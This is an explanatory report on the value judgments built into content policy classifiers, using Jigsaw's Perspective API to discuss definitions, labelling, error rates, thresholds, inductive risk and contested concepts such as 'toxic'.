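# Value Judgments in Content Policy Classifiers: Definitions, Guidelines, Labels and Thresholds

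## What a policy classifier is and what "neutral" could mean

A policy classifier is software that scores or sorts texts by whether they break a stated rule. The rule may forbid hate speech, threats, insults or instructions for making a weapon. Newspapers use classifiers on reader comments, social media companies on posts, and AI developers on chatbot requests and responses. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes an older technique, hashing, in which a platform converts a known image or video into a string of characters and looks for copies of it. Once someone has decided which files to look for, there is little room to dispute a match. A classifier, however, has to apply a rule to sentences that nobody has judged before.

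Companies and reporters often describe these systems in the language of measurement. In 2021 VentureBeat, paraphrasing engineers at Google's Jigsaw unit, wrote that their tool had become better at detecting "objective" hate speech and toxicity. That tool, Perspective API, is this report's recurring example because outsiders know an unusual amount about how Jigsaw built it. (An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.) Jigsaw launched it in February 2017, after The New York Times and Wikipedia had worked with it for months, according to Fortune (2017). A website sends in a comment and gets back a score for "toxicity", which roughly means rudeness that may drive people out of a discussion. The service is free, and many publishers adopted it. Jigsaw (2021) announced that it was processing 500 million requests a day. An undated Jigsaw page, *Supporting Online Conversations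 at Scale with AI*, says that more than 1,000 partners use it almost two billion times a day, in 18 languages. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites weaker demand for a standalone tool and Jigsaw's own new priorities.

Researchers also came to depend on Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Eighteen are general critiques, and 83 treat Perspective as an object of study, usually by testing it against a benchmark. The other 140 use it as a measuring instrument. Of these, 50 measure the tone of online debate, 29 filter training text for language models, and 61 score what language models write. Choices that Jigsaw made with comment sections in mind therefore became part of safety scores for AI systems and published findings about politics.

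### From rule to action

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the council has voted to close a library, and a reader comments, "Whoever voted for this is a moron." What happens to the comment depends on decisions people made before the reader typed it.

First, someone wants a rule. The newspaper's editor decides that comments should be civil, and could have decided otherwise. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video-game culture. The developers concluded that abuse silences people, so they presented moderation as a way to protect expression. A team that had first met with writers whose posts a moderator had wrongly deleted might have set itself a different problem.

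"Civil" is still too vague for software. Someone has to write a category definition, which states what counts as an instance of the banned class, and decide whether it covers insults to public officials, swearing at nobody in particular, and sarcasm. Then the developers choose example texts. Those for Perspective's main model included comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue over articles. A separate set of models was trained on 16 million moderated comments from The New York Times, going back to 2007. The labels were the reasons moderators had recorded for rejecting comments, years before anyone thought of training software on them. Bassey Etim, a former community editor there, recalls in Rieder and Skop's article that most rejections carried the single tag "inflammatory", and that the newspaper would have used more specific tags had it known how they would be used. A model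 trained on Wikipedia arguments may judge a remark about a library vote quite differently from one trained on news comments.

Suppose the developers' sample contains a comment nearly identical to the library comment. The developers send it to labellers, who mark examples as inside or outside the category, along with an annotation guideline on how to apply the definition. Jigsaw's guideline contained a definition, eight examples and a four-point rating scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. They had first taken a test on comments for which somebody had already decided the "correct" answers.

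Six of ten labellers call the comment toxic and four do not. The developers need an aggregation rule to turn the ten answers into one label. The comment is toxic under a majority vote but not under a rule that requires eight votes. The developers could also give some labellers' answers more weight than others'. When Jigsaw released a set of individual ratings, VentureBeat reported the company's suggestion that weighting raters by expertise or background might improve accuracy.

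Training comes next. The software represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the training procedure adjusts a neural network so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Engineers choose the technique and decide when the result is good enough. Scoring, unlike the earlier steps, involves no human choice. When the real comment arrives from the newspaper's website, the network computes a score, say 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

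The newspaper must set a threshold, the score above which its system acts, and decide what the action is. Google's launch post, *When computers learn to swear*, listed several options: a publisher could send high-scoring comments to its own moderators, show writers the score as they type, or let readers sort by it. Administrators of forums that run on Discourse software could set one threshold for warning a user before posting and another for flagging a post to a moderator. Kayyali describes platforms that send a post to a human reviewer at a lower score and remove it automatically only at a very high one. So the same score of 0.81 can lead to publication, a warning, human review or deletion. Jigsaw's documentation discouraged clients from fully automating moderation.

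### Value judgments and their neighbours

Many of these choices are value judgments. A value judgment is a judgment about what is good, bad, permissible or more important, and facts alone do not settle it. Facts such as how many readers leave after seeing insults, or whether councillors resign over them, are relevant to whether the newspaper should publish the library comment. But an editor who knew these facts would still have to weigh a councillor's dignity against a resident's freedom to be rude about a public decision.

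Factual errors, personal tastes and political bias can all look like value judgments. A labeller who thinks that "moron" refers to another commenter has made a factual error, which rereading the thread will correct. A moderator's dislike of exclamation marks is a personal taste, and it needs no justification unless it affects which comments appear. Political bias is favour towards one party or camp. The newspaper would show it by holding the comment when the councillor is a conservative and publishing it when the councillor is a socialist. A ban on insulting any councillor rests on a value judgment but does not, on its face, favour a party. Bias can also arise without anyone deciding to favour a side, if the example texts come mostly from one side's forums.

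*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that one cannot avoid taking some position on any political topic, partly because the ideal of neutrality itself affirms tolerance and civility. That seems right, but preferring civility commits an editor to much less than preferring a party does, and an editor who values civility can still work hard to avoid favoring a party.

A choice can be a value judgment and still have better and worse answers. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) distinguishes relativism, which holds that all values are equally valid, from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism, which holds that there are several genuine human values and that they sometimes conflict irreconcilably. People who disagree honestly can also be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that even defenders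 of state neutrality accept that people can reason well and hold wrong views. A rule against all criticism of the mayor, for example, would express a bad value judgment because it would put one official's comfort above everyone's ability to hold that official to account.

### Three senses of "neutral"

A person who calls a classifier neutral may mean that the same rule applies to every author (*even application*). They may instead mean that the reasons for the rule do not depend on an outlook that reasonable people dispute, such as a religious doctrine or a particular picture of the good life (*neutral justification*), or that the rule burdens all groups about equally (*equal effect*). Philosophers developed most of these ideas with governments in mind, and whether a newspaper or a technology company owes anyone neutrality is a separate question.

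A policy can easily be neutral in one sense but not in another. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political theorist Patten imagines a public field that a local authority opens to any group wanting to play a team sport. Softball players and cricketers have the same rights, but too few people in the town want cricket to make up a game, so the policy helps softball players a great deal and cricketers hardly at all.

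A comment section can produce the same pattern. Suppose a site bans swear words, and its software holds every comment that contains one and no others. An angling club and a church choir each post 500 comments. The software holds 60 from the anglers, who swear more, and five from the choir. The site has applied its rule evenly, but the rule affects the anglers much more. Now suppose the site changes the rule to forbid only insults but keeps the same software. The software still runs the same computation on everyone's comments, but it now wrongly holds comments from anglers who have insulted nobody, so the site no longer applies its rule evenly. Defenders of automated moderation can fairly point out that the software doesn't take into account who is typing, but this only guarantees that every comment goes through the same computation.

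Each sense runs into problems as a full definition of neutrality. Patten objects that neutral justification permits too much. A government might establish the majority's church purely to strengthen public order, without any view on whether the religion is true, and most people would still call that taking sides. The same applies to a site that bans jokes about only one religion to keep its subscribers. Equal effect is too strict, since almost no policy achieves it. Even basic liberties make life harder for unpopular ways of living, which lose members when people are free to leave. Patten proposes that policies should be equally accommodating towards rival ways of life, which requires more than applying them evenly. A tax of 25 per cent on the goods one group uses and 15 per cent on the goods another uses fails this test even if every buyer pays the posted rate.

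On Dai and Xiao's reading, John Rawls held that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect cannot all hold at once, and thought it futile to try to counteract unequal effects. They also cite Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so a rule could be more neutral than its rivals without being completely neutral. Any demand for neutrality must also be justified by some value, such as equality or autonomy. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* concludes that such a principle cannot require neutrality about *all* values. Patten accepts this, holding that a state should be neutral between ways of life because fairness matters, even though fairness is not a neutral value.

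### Counting errors

To check whether a system applies its rule evenly, or burdens groups equally, one has to count its mistakes. Take 1,000 invented posts, of which 100 break the rule, and a classifier with a fixed threshold:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Permitted | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Four common measures come straight from these cells:

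| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of permitted posts wrongly flagged | 45 / 900 | 5% |
| False negative rate | Share of rule-breaking posts missed | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Accuracy | Share of all posts sorted correctly | 935 / 1,000 | 93.5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that do break the rule | 80 / 125 | 64% |

The results differ so much that Kayyali warns against taking a platform's claim of "99% accurate" at face value, since the platform may mean any of several measures. Accuracy especially overstates a classifier's performance when violations are rare. A classifier that flagged nothing would classify 900 of these 1,000 posts correctly, giving it an accuracy of 90 per cent.

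A fifth measure, AUC (area under the curve), describes how well the scores rank texts over all possible thresholds. Pairing each of the 100 rule-breaking posts with each of the 900 permitted ones gives 90,000 pairs. AUC is the share of pairs in which the rule-breaking post has the higher score, with ties counting half. Random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1; an AUC of 0.95 means the ranking is right in 85,500 pairs. AUC does not measure how many permitted posts a site will hold back, because that depends on the site's threshold.

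All five figures are calculated as if the labels were correct. If two of the six labellers who called the library comment toxic had voted the other way, a correct flag would become a false positive with no change in the software. Hartmann and colleagues make a similar point about tests of Perspective. When a benchmark's labels are derived from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's training data, good results show that Perspective follows the scheme, but not that the scheme captures toxicity.

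The measures also constrain one another. Write *p* for the prevalence of violations, the share of posts that break the rule. Dai and Xiao reproduce a formula from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

With the figures above, 0.1/0.9 × 0.36/0.64 × 0.8 comes to 0.05, which matches the classifier's false positive rate. If the same classifier, with the same two error rates, is applied to 1,000 posts from a group in which only 20 break the rule, it catches 16 of those and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980, so its precision drops to about 25 per cent. A permitted post has the same 5 per cent chance of being flagged in either group, but about three in four flagged posts from the second group are permitted, compared with roughly one in three from the first. A moderator who trusts all flags equally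 will therefore wrong the second group's flagged authors far more often.

"Equal effect" can therefore mean equal error rates or equal precision. A classifier cannot achieve both exactly unless the two groups have the same prevalence or it makes no mistakes. The conflict is often milder in practice than in theory. Dai and Xiao cite Bell and colleagues, who ran tests on 18 real-world datasets and found many models that came close to satisfying several fairness measures at once when they allowed small gaps between groups.

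## The argument that no classifier can be free of values

Some philosophers of science think that no improvement to a classifier, even one that made its mistakes less unequal, would remove the value judgments, because anyone who draws a conclusion from incomplete evidence has to make some. They developed this argument about scientists, long before anyone automated moderation.

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), reads the claim that an algorithm is value-laden as a claim about the people who designed it, and draws on the philosopher Zina Ward to distinguish values that cause a choice from values that are reasons for it. Values cause a choice when, for example, a newspaper installs a comment filter because its editor cares about civility. Nearly everything people make depends on values in that sense, so the claim is trivial. The more interesting question is whether engineers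 need values among their reasons when they decide how the filter should tell comments apart.

### From belt buckles to comments

The classic argument comes from Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner wanted to show that values enter the scientist's own work even when the scientist does it perfectly. He thought the usual arguments, based on scientists' choice of problems and their likes and dislikes, were weak. A critic can reply that the choice of problem comes before the science and that a good scientist keeps likes and dislikes out of it. A developer who chose to detect threats instead of spam could likewise reply that this choice came before the work of building the classifier.

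Suppose the newspaper forbids threats, and under the report about the library a reader writes, "Someone should pay that councillor a visit tonight." The hypothesis is "this post breaks the rule". Rudner's premises then run as follows:

1. *Scientists accept and reject hypotheses.* The newspaper's system does something similar when it holds the comment as a threat or publishes it.
2. *Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.* The system has the words and perhaps the rest of the thread. The writer may want somebody to hurt the councillor, or may want neighbours to go and argue with her. More examples of similar comments would reduce the doubt without removing it.
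3. *Whoever accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.* Someone at the newspaper, or at the company that supplies its software, has to settle how likely a threat must be before the system holds a comment.
4. *How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.* If the newspaper publishes a real threat, the councillor may get hurt. If it holds a call to lobby her, it has silenced a constituent on the night it mattered.

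Someone has to compare those two harms, and the comparison is a value judgment.

In Rudner's factory examples, we would want strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Johnson gives a machine-learning example in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024). Software that recognises human shapes can be acceptable at 75 per cent accuracy if it switches on office lights, but it should be nearly perfect if it stops a self-driving car from hitting people. These examples involve what philosophers call *inductive risk*, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on uncertain evidence.

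Rudner claimed that accepting a hypothesis commits scientists to some weighting of these harms, whether or not they weigh them consciously. An engineer who leaves a filter at a default threshold of 0.5 may never have thought about councillors or constituents, but the threshold still determines how many mistakes of one kind the filter makes to avoid a mistake of the other kind.

The argument arguably fits moderation better than science, since a filter that holds a comment affects its writer, whereas a physicist may accept a hypothesis without acting on it. But the argument covers only doubt about facts, such as what the writer meant. Labellers who disagree about whether "moron" is toxic may agree on every fact and still differ over what the category covers, especially since words like "toxic" both describe and evaluate.

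### Shipping the score

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from Rudner's premise. If accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, Jeffrey argued, then accepting hypotheses is not the scientist's job. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the same evidence might justify inoculating the monkeys but not the children. A scientist who accepts the hypothesis for all purposes makes a single decision for both the doctor and the vet. Jeffrey thought the scientist should instead report a probability and let each of them decide.

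Jeffrey shows how they would do it with a skater at a frozen lake. The skater thinks it four times as likely that the ice will hold as that it will break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the sum is 4 − 1 = 3, so the skater should try the ice. For someone who thinks a soaking ten times as bad, the sum is 4 − 10 = −6, and that person should stay on the bank. Both can use the same report about the ice. (Similar arithmetic turns the costs of a classifier's errors into a threshold.)

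Applied to classifiers, Jeffrey's reply is that developers can provide scores and let customers set the thresholds, which is roughly how Jigsaw ran Perspective. Johnson considers the same defence of COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker's guide assigns the software to assessment, the first of five steps, and leaves interpretation and planning to practitioners. On this view, the judge takes the inductive risk rather than the programmer.

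This position has merit, since a children's site and a forum for war reporters can use the same scores but hold back very different comments, and each can defend its threshold to its own readers. But Jeffrey himself did not find the position fully satisfactory, and Rudner had already written a reply to it. Rudner argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and so still makes a value judgment, one step earlier.

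That answer seems insufficient on its own. Johnson reports the reply that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. For example, a forecaster can give a 70 per cent chance of rain without first deciding whether 70 is "certain enough".

Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, repeats Rudner's point and adds a better one about how people produce the data behind the probabilities. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin for two years, gave a fourth group none, and then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other teams re-read the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. For each doubtful slide, a reader had to risk either a false alarm, which could lead to needless regulation, or a miss,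 which could leave people exposed. Officials in Maine weakened the state's water standards based on an industry-sponsored re-reading.

Labellers are in much the same position as the people reading the slides. Suppose one company tells its labellers to mark doubtful comments as threats, as a precaution, and another tells them to mark only clear ones. The first company's software might give the comment about the visit a score of 0.7 and the second company's 0.4. A newspaper that buys the first service can set its own threshold, but the company has already resolved many doubtful cases in favour of caution, and the newspaper can't tell this from the score alone.

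The company could report how uncertain its labels are, but Douglas thinks uncertainty is often hard to report well. For example, researchers who study causes of death rely on death certificates, which are particularly unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rates well enough to calculate their effect on the results. She accepts that values have little or no role when the uncertainty is tiny or nobody could foresee the consequences of a mistake. Most labellers would agree about a comment that threatens to kill a named person and gives her address and a time, so the argument applies to comments that are harder to classify.

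Johnson adds that most machine-learning systems don't just estimate probabilities but also sort people or things into classes. COMPAS only reports a score, but she cites evidence that its scores sway judges' rulings. The division of labour that Jeffrey wanted may therefore fail in practice, since the people who receive the scores defer to them.

### Choices made during training

Values can also affect a classifier during training, after the labelling and before anyone sets a threshold. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, examines binary classifiers, which sort cases into two classes. Training minimizes the total penalty for mistakes, and the developer may assign different penalties to false positives and false negatives.

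Karaca's main example is a bank that sorts loan applicants into low and high risk. A bank that cares most about security sets a high penalty for lending to someone who will default, while one more willing to take risks sets a high penalty for turning away someone who would have repaid. Training on the same records with these different penalties produces two different models. Similarly, a newspaper's supplier could count a missed threat as ten times worse than a wrongly held comment, or as equally bad, and the resulting models could score the comment about the visit differently.

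Karaca concludes that this conflicts with Jeffrey, since the people who build the model have to judge the social harm of its errors before there is anything to report. That is a little too strong, because a developer can often train with equal penalties for both kinds of error, check that the scores match how often labellers call such comments threats, and let each customer decide afterwards how to weigh the errors. Karaca treats training with equal penalties as only aiming for accuracy. Sterkenburg replies that evidence doesn't determine that choice either, even if it expresses no obvious social value.

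Karaca also limits the argument, holding that once someone has chosen the test examples and their labels, checking a model's predictions against those labels involves no social values. For example, people with opposite views about free speech should get the same number when they count the labelled threats a classifier missed.

Johnson's case is broader than Karaca's because it does not depend on penalties. It starts from *underdetermination*, the fact that any limited set of data is compatible with more than one general conclusion. Suppose every threat in a set of training comments contains a violent verb and names a person, and none of the permitted comments contains a violent verb. A model that flags violent verbs fits the set perfectly, and so does a model that flags them only alongside a name. But the first will flag "I could murder a sandwich," and the second will allow "I'm going to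 burn this library down tonight." The training comments give the developer no basis for choosing between the two models.

Developers therefore need a further principle, such as "prefer the simpler model". Johnson, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, argues that such principles are less neutral than they look. American regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. About twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice what they should take, leaving many of them unfit to drive the next morning. On Johnson's account, the trials had favored simplicity by treating male bodies as the standard, and simplicity seemed harmless because men were already privileged. She concludes that nobody can cleanly separate values that serve truth from social and political ones.

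Sterkenburg considers this inference hasty, because developers can often fill the gap with what they know about the subject. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten digits, and they based its design on a fact about images, which is that a detector for some feature, such as an edge, is useful all over an image. Sterkenburg also points out that if Johnson is asking for the kind of ultimate justification that David Hume thought no inference from past to future could have, moral values could not supply it either.

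Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees that people who build real systems cannot avoid choices that go beyond truth-seeking. LeCun's team could not train directly on the number of misread digits because their method needed a smoother measure of error, so they picked one that worked. They chose the network's starting values partly for convenience. Their training digits came from envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and someone had to judge that these represented handwriting well enough.

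Sterkenburg leaves open whether practical convenience belongs with ethical and social values. In moderation, at least, choosing what is convenient often has ethical consequences. If a company picks a small model because it is cheap to run, and the model cannot recognise sarcasm, its mistakes harm sarcastic users. Johnson's conclusion therefore looks right about most deployed classifiers, though more because of what engineers have to do in practice than because of underdetermination in general. Sterkenburg also sets aside the argument from inductive risk, while noting that philosophers generally consider it the strongest of its kind.

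### The danger of wishful thinking

Some philosophers still defend the *value-free ideal*, which holds that social and moral values should play no part in judging what the evidence supports. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that Rudner and Douglas infer too much from the fact that scientists can be wrong. In their view, scientists need standards for how much evidence is enough, but can set them to serve the aim of finding things out. Economists and psychologists with opposed politics use the same 5 per cent limit on false alarms in statistical tests. Particle physicists use a far stricter limit, and Uygun Tunç and Tunç attribute the difference to factors such as typical sample sizes and how many of the hypotheses in a field are likely to be true.

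Uygun Tunç and Tunç also warn of wishful thinking. If social values may move the standard of evidence, people can lower it until a claim they like passes, or raise it until one they dislike fails. They cite an experiment in which Simmons and colleagues showed that, with loose enough standards, researchers can find statistical support for the idea that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger. Douglas's safeguard lets values affect how much evidence we demand but never count as evidence themselves. Uygun Tunç and Tunç reply that this safeguard makes no difference once someone has moved the standard far enough.

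A classifier tuned for one use can mislead in another. Suppose a filter flags 125 of 1,000 comments when only 100 break the rule. A newspaper might be happy with it, because a moderator can release the harmless comments. But if a campaign group uses the same filter to report that one comment in eight is abusive, the group overstates the problem by a quarter. Researchers who use Perspective to measure the tone of online debate also need an accurate estimate, and a tool tuned to err on the side of caution may not give them one.

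Uygun Tunç and Tunç borrow the philosopher Isaac Levi's distinction between deciding what the evidence supports and deciding how to act. This distinction protects the estimate of how many comments are abusive from the argument that it must involve value judgments. It does much less to protect the filter, because holding a comment is an action. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but repairs it for scientists who advise policy makers. A company that sells toxicity scores to publishers is more like an adviser than a laboratory scientist, since it knows roughly what its customers will do with the scores.

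As a precaution against what the warning describes, a newspaper can fix its threshold before it knows whose comments the filter will hold, so that the editor cannot adjust it to spare a friend.

### "The values are in the policy"

Many developers would accept most of this and still think their software is neutral. They would argue that the editor decided to forbid threats and answers to the readers for that decision. The engineers only carry out the rule, like a postal clerk who charges listed prices but has no say in them. On this view, a classifier is neutral if it applies the policy faithfully, whatever values the policy contains.

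The objection is right that making a rule is different from bending it, and that engineers should not slip their own opinions into an editor's policy. But two clerks with working scales will charge the same price, while two competent teams given the sentence "Comments must not threaten anyone" can build classifiers that behave quite differently.

Suppose each team tests its classifier on the same 1,000 comments, and everyone agrees which 100 of them are threats:

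| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats held | 80 | 55 |
| Threats missed | 20 | 45 |
| Permitted comments wrongly held | 45 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 93.5% |

Each classifier makes 65 mistakes, but Team A's catches more threats and Team B's interferes with fewer innocent people. The policy sentence forbids threats but doesn't specify which mistakes are preferable, so it doesn't determine which classifier is more faithful to it. Karaca makes the same point about comparing models in general. When one model catches more of what it should and the other raises fewer false alarms, the choice depends on how the user weighs those two benefits.

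In practice the teams would not agree about the labels either. "Faithfully" could mean following the policy's words, its purpose, the editor's intention, or ordinary readers' understanding of the rule. The comment about the visit contains no threatening word, so a team that follows the words might publish it. If the purpose is to let councillors work without fear, a team could reasonably hold it. The editor may never have thought about such comments, and so may have had no intention about them. If ordinary readers are the standard, someone has to decide which readers to ask.

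Sterkenburg considers a more careful version of the objection, which treats the penalties for mistakes, and any requirement of fairness between groups, as part of stating the problem and leaves engineers only to solve it. Sterkenburg finds this division helpful for theory but doubts that it holds in real projects. LeCun's team, for instance, chose their measure of error partly because their training method required it, so how they solved the problem affected how they stated it.

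Still, the teams can ask the editor whether to hold a comment that is probably innocent but might be a threat, and how many harmless comments they may hold to catch one more threat. The editor's answers are value judgments, made by the person who should make them according to the objection. After fifty such questions, the editor's one sentence will have become a manual, and the two classifiers will probably agree much more often. So developers can work towards what the objection describes, though engineers who receive one sentence and never ask have not achieved it. A team that has done this work has a much better claim to neutrality than one that guessed.

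The word "faithfully" still has meaning even though it leaves some cases open. A classifier that held every comment containing the word "councillor" would be unfaithful on any reading. If Team B's software misses threats only because somebody loaded the wrong file, the team has made a mistake that it can fix without debating values.

### Choices that people can inspect and defend

Rudner thought that scientists who refuse to examine their value judgments make them haphazardly, and that objectivity requires being precise about which ones they are making. This is nearly the opposite of concluding that classifiers are just somebody's opinions.

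Developers can disclose these choices even if they can't avoid making them. Karaca points out that nobody can follow in detail how training adjusts the numbers inside a large network, but outsiders can find out which examples the developers used, what penalties they set and why. Developers make these decisions before training begins and can write them down.

Choices about which errors to accept need not be arbitrary. Douglas observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts accept that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Both accept more of one kind of error to reduce another, and both can give good reasons. A newspaper also has a good reason to hold a few harmless comments for ten minutes so that a moderator can catch a death threat, but it would need a better reason to delete those harmless comments permanently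 without telling anyone.

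## How category definitions carry values

More evidence about what a comment's writer meant can reduce the inductive risk, but it cannot determine what "toxic" should cover. Whoever defines the category has to decide that.

### Words that describe and judge

In 1985 the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term *thick concepts* for concepts that both describe and evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts "selfish" with "bad". Calling an act bad condemns it but says very little about it, while calling it selfish also says that the person put her own interests ahead of other people's. Williams held that our use of thick concepts depends on what the world is like, and that these concepts also guide our actions. If an act is selfish, for example, that is often a reason not to do it.

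"Rude", "hateful" and "unsafe" seem to work the same way. A moderator who calls a comment hateful describes its content and also marks it as a candidate for removal, whereas saying that the comment contains six words implies nothing about what to do with it.

It would help developers if such words could be separated into a neutral description and a value judgment. Labellers and software could then check whether content fits the description and leave the value judgment to the editor, much as Jeffrey's scientist reports a probability and leaves the decision to others.

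Philippa Foot proposed a description of this kind in 1958. She argued that a remark is rude if it causes offence by indicating lack of respect, and that nobody can consistently accept that description of a remark and deny that it is rude. Foot wanted to show that some evaluations follow from facts. A common reply, modelled on one by R. M. Hare, uses the word "lewd". People can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and still see nothing wrong with it, so the description alone doesn't commit them to condemning the dance. This reply counts against Foot's inference, but it helps the developer because it suggests that people with opposed values can share a description.

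John McDowell's argument supports the opposite view. He considers an outsider who cannot even imagine sharing the sexual morality behind the word "lewd". If a neutral description matched the word exactly, the outsider could learn it and then predict which new displays the insiders would call lewd. McDowell thought no such outsider could make these predictions. Comments under the library report seem to support him. "Perhaps a grown-up could explain the budget to the councillor" contains no rude word, and a reader recognises it as rude only by understanding what respect people owe an adult in public office.

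A classifier looks a lot like McDowell's outsider, since it has no moral outlook and predicts from patterns in text. If it did well on new and varied comments, that would be some evidence against his premise. The category still would not be neutral, because the classifier would have learned the pattern from labellers who understood the insult, and labellers with different ideas about respect would have given it a different pattern.

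Some philosophers accept that the two parts are separable but think the description does little to determine when the word applies. On Stephan Burton's analysis, "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". Not every instance qualifies, and the meaning of the word doesn't determine which ones do. If "rude" works like this, the two parts can be separated in principle, but this doesn't give the developer a checklist, because someone still has to decide which ways of showing disrespect are bad enough to count.

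The description in "unsafe" is easier to separate from the value judgment, at least in narrow cases. Two chemists can agree that a text gives working instructions for making a nerve agent even if only one of them wants to suppress it. Developers of guard models, the language models that check text against a policy, often replace "unsafe" with a list of narrower descriptions of this kind. The value judgment is then mostly in choosing which categories to list. "Toxic" and "hateful" are harder to replace this way, because their usual explanations rely on other words that mix description and evaluation, such as "disrespectful".

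### Concepts that people go on contesting

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described concepts whose proper use inevitably involves endless disputes about that use. He imagined a championship in a game similar to skittles, with no points or judges. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters sincerely call it the champion because they think it plays the game best. His real examples include art and democracy. Democracy may mean mainly that citizens can remove a government, that anyone can rise to political office, or that people take part in politics all the time. People can rank these differently without misunderstanding the word.

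Gallie set five conditions for an essentially contested concept. People must use it to credit somebody with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently. What counts as the achievement must be able to change with circumstances, and rival users must recognise that others contest their use of the concept. He added two more conditions to distinguish a contested concept from a merely confused one. The rivals must all look back to a shared model, as democrats look back to a tradition of revolts and reforms, and it must be plausible that their competition helps to sustain or improve the achievement.

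"Toxic" meets these conditions badly, because it names a failing and nobody looks back to a shared model of toxicity. "A good public discussion" is a better candidate, since it combines frankness, courtesy and participation by people who might otherwise keep quiet. Anyone who defines toxicity has to rank these three qualities, and an editor who puts frankness first will want a narrower definition than one who puts participation first.

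The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* calls its subject "essentially contested", but also draws on a different diagnosis by Alexander Brown. Brown's *What Is Hate Speech?* (2017) treats the term as covering a family of meanings that resemble one another. Giving each meaning its own label can clear up the confusion if people are simply using one term for several things, but it will not end the argument if they are contesting a single concept in Gallie's sense. Brown's diagnosis fits much of the confusion between research datasets. Public disputes look more like the contests Gallie describes, because the side whose definition prevails can use the term to condemn the other side's speech.

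### Perspective's definition of toxicity

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and also likely to make people leave a discussion. A comment needs only one of the three adjectives to meet the first condition. "Rude" is Foot's example of a thick concept. "Disrespectful" depends on how much respect the target deserves, and residents may think a councillor who closes libraries deserves less than a librarian does. "Unreasonable" could cover a courteous comment that makes a baseless claim about why the council closed the library.

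The second part of the definition still relies on judgment, although it sounds more scientific because people either leave a discussion or stay. The crowdworkers who rated Perspective's training comments did not watch anybody leave, so they had to guess. The definition also doesn't specify how likely people must be to leave, or which people count. For example, a remark about women drivers may make most of the women in a thread leave but none of the men.

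Hartmann and colleagues found that the labelling scheme did not match this definition. The public wording requires both conditions, rudeness (in its broad sense) and a likely departure, but the scheme let labellers mark a comment as toxic if it met either one. Four invented comments show the difference:

| Comment under the library report | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable | Likely to make people leave | Public definition | Labelling scheme |
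|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're a moron, and so is anyone who agrees with you." | Yes | Yes | Toxic | Toxic |
| "What idiot wrote this headline?" | Yes | No | Not toxic | Toxic |
| A calm, detailed account of a stabbing outside the library | No | Yes | Not toxic | Toxic |
| "The library closes in June." | No | No | Not toxic | Not toxic |

The labelling scheme can cover many more comments than the public definition. Suppose that out of 1,000 comments, 120 are rude, 80 are likely to make people leave, and 50 are both. The public definition requires both properties and covers 50 comments, while the labelling scheme requires only one and covers 120 + 80 − 50 = 150. A newspaper that installed the software after reading the definition would get a much stricter filter than it expected, even if the software reproduced its labels perfectly.

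Jigsaw's Perspective also scored comments for threats, insults, profanity and attacks on identity. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw gave each of these categories a one-sentence definition without explaining how they relate to toxicity as a whole. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, examined a set of Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw released for a public competition. The labeling instructions treated threats and insults as types of toxicity, yet 301 comments were labeled "insult" but not "toxic", and 22 were labeled "threat" but not "toxic".

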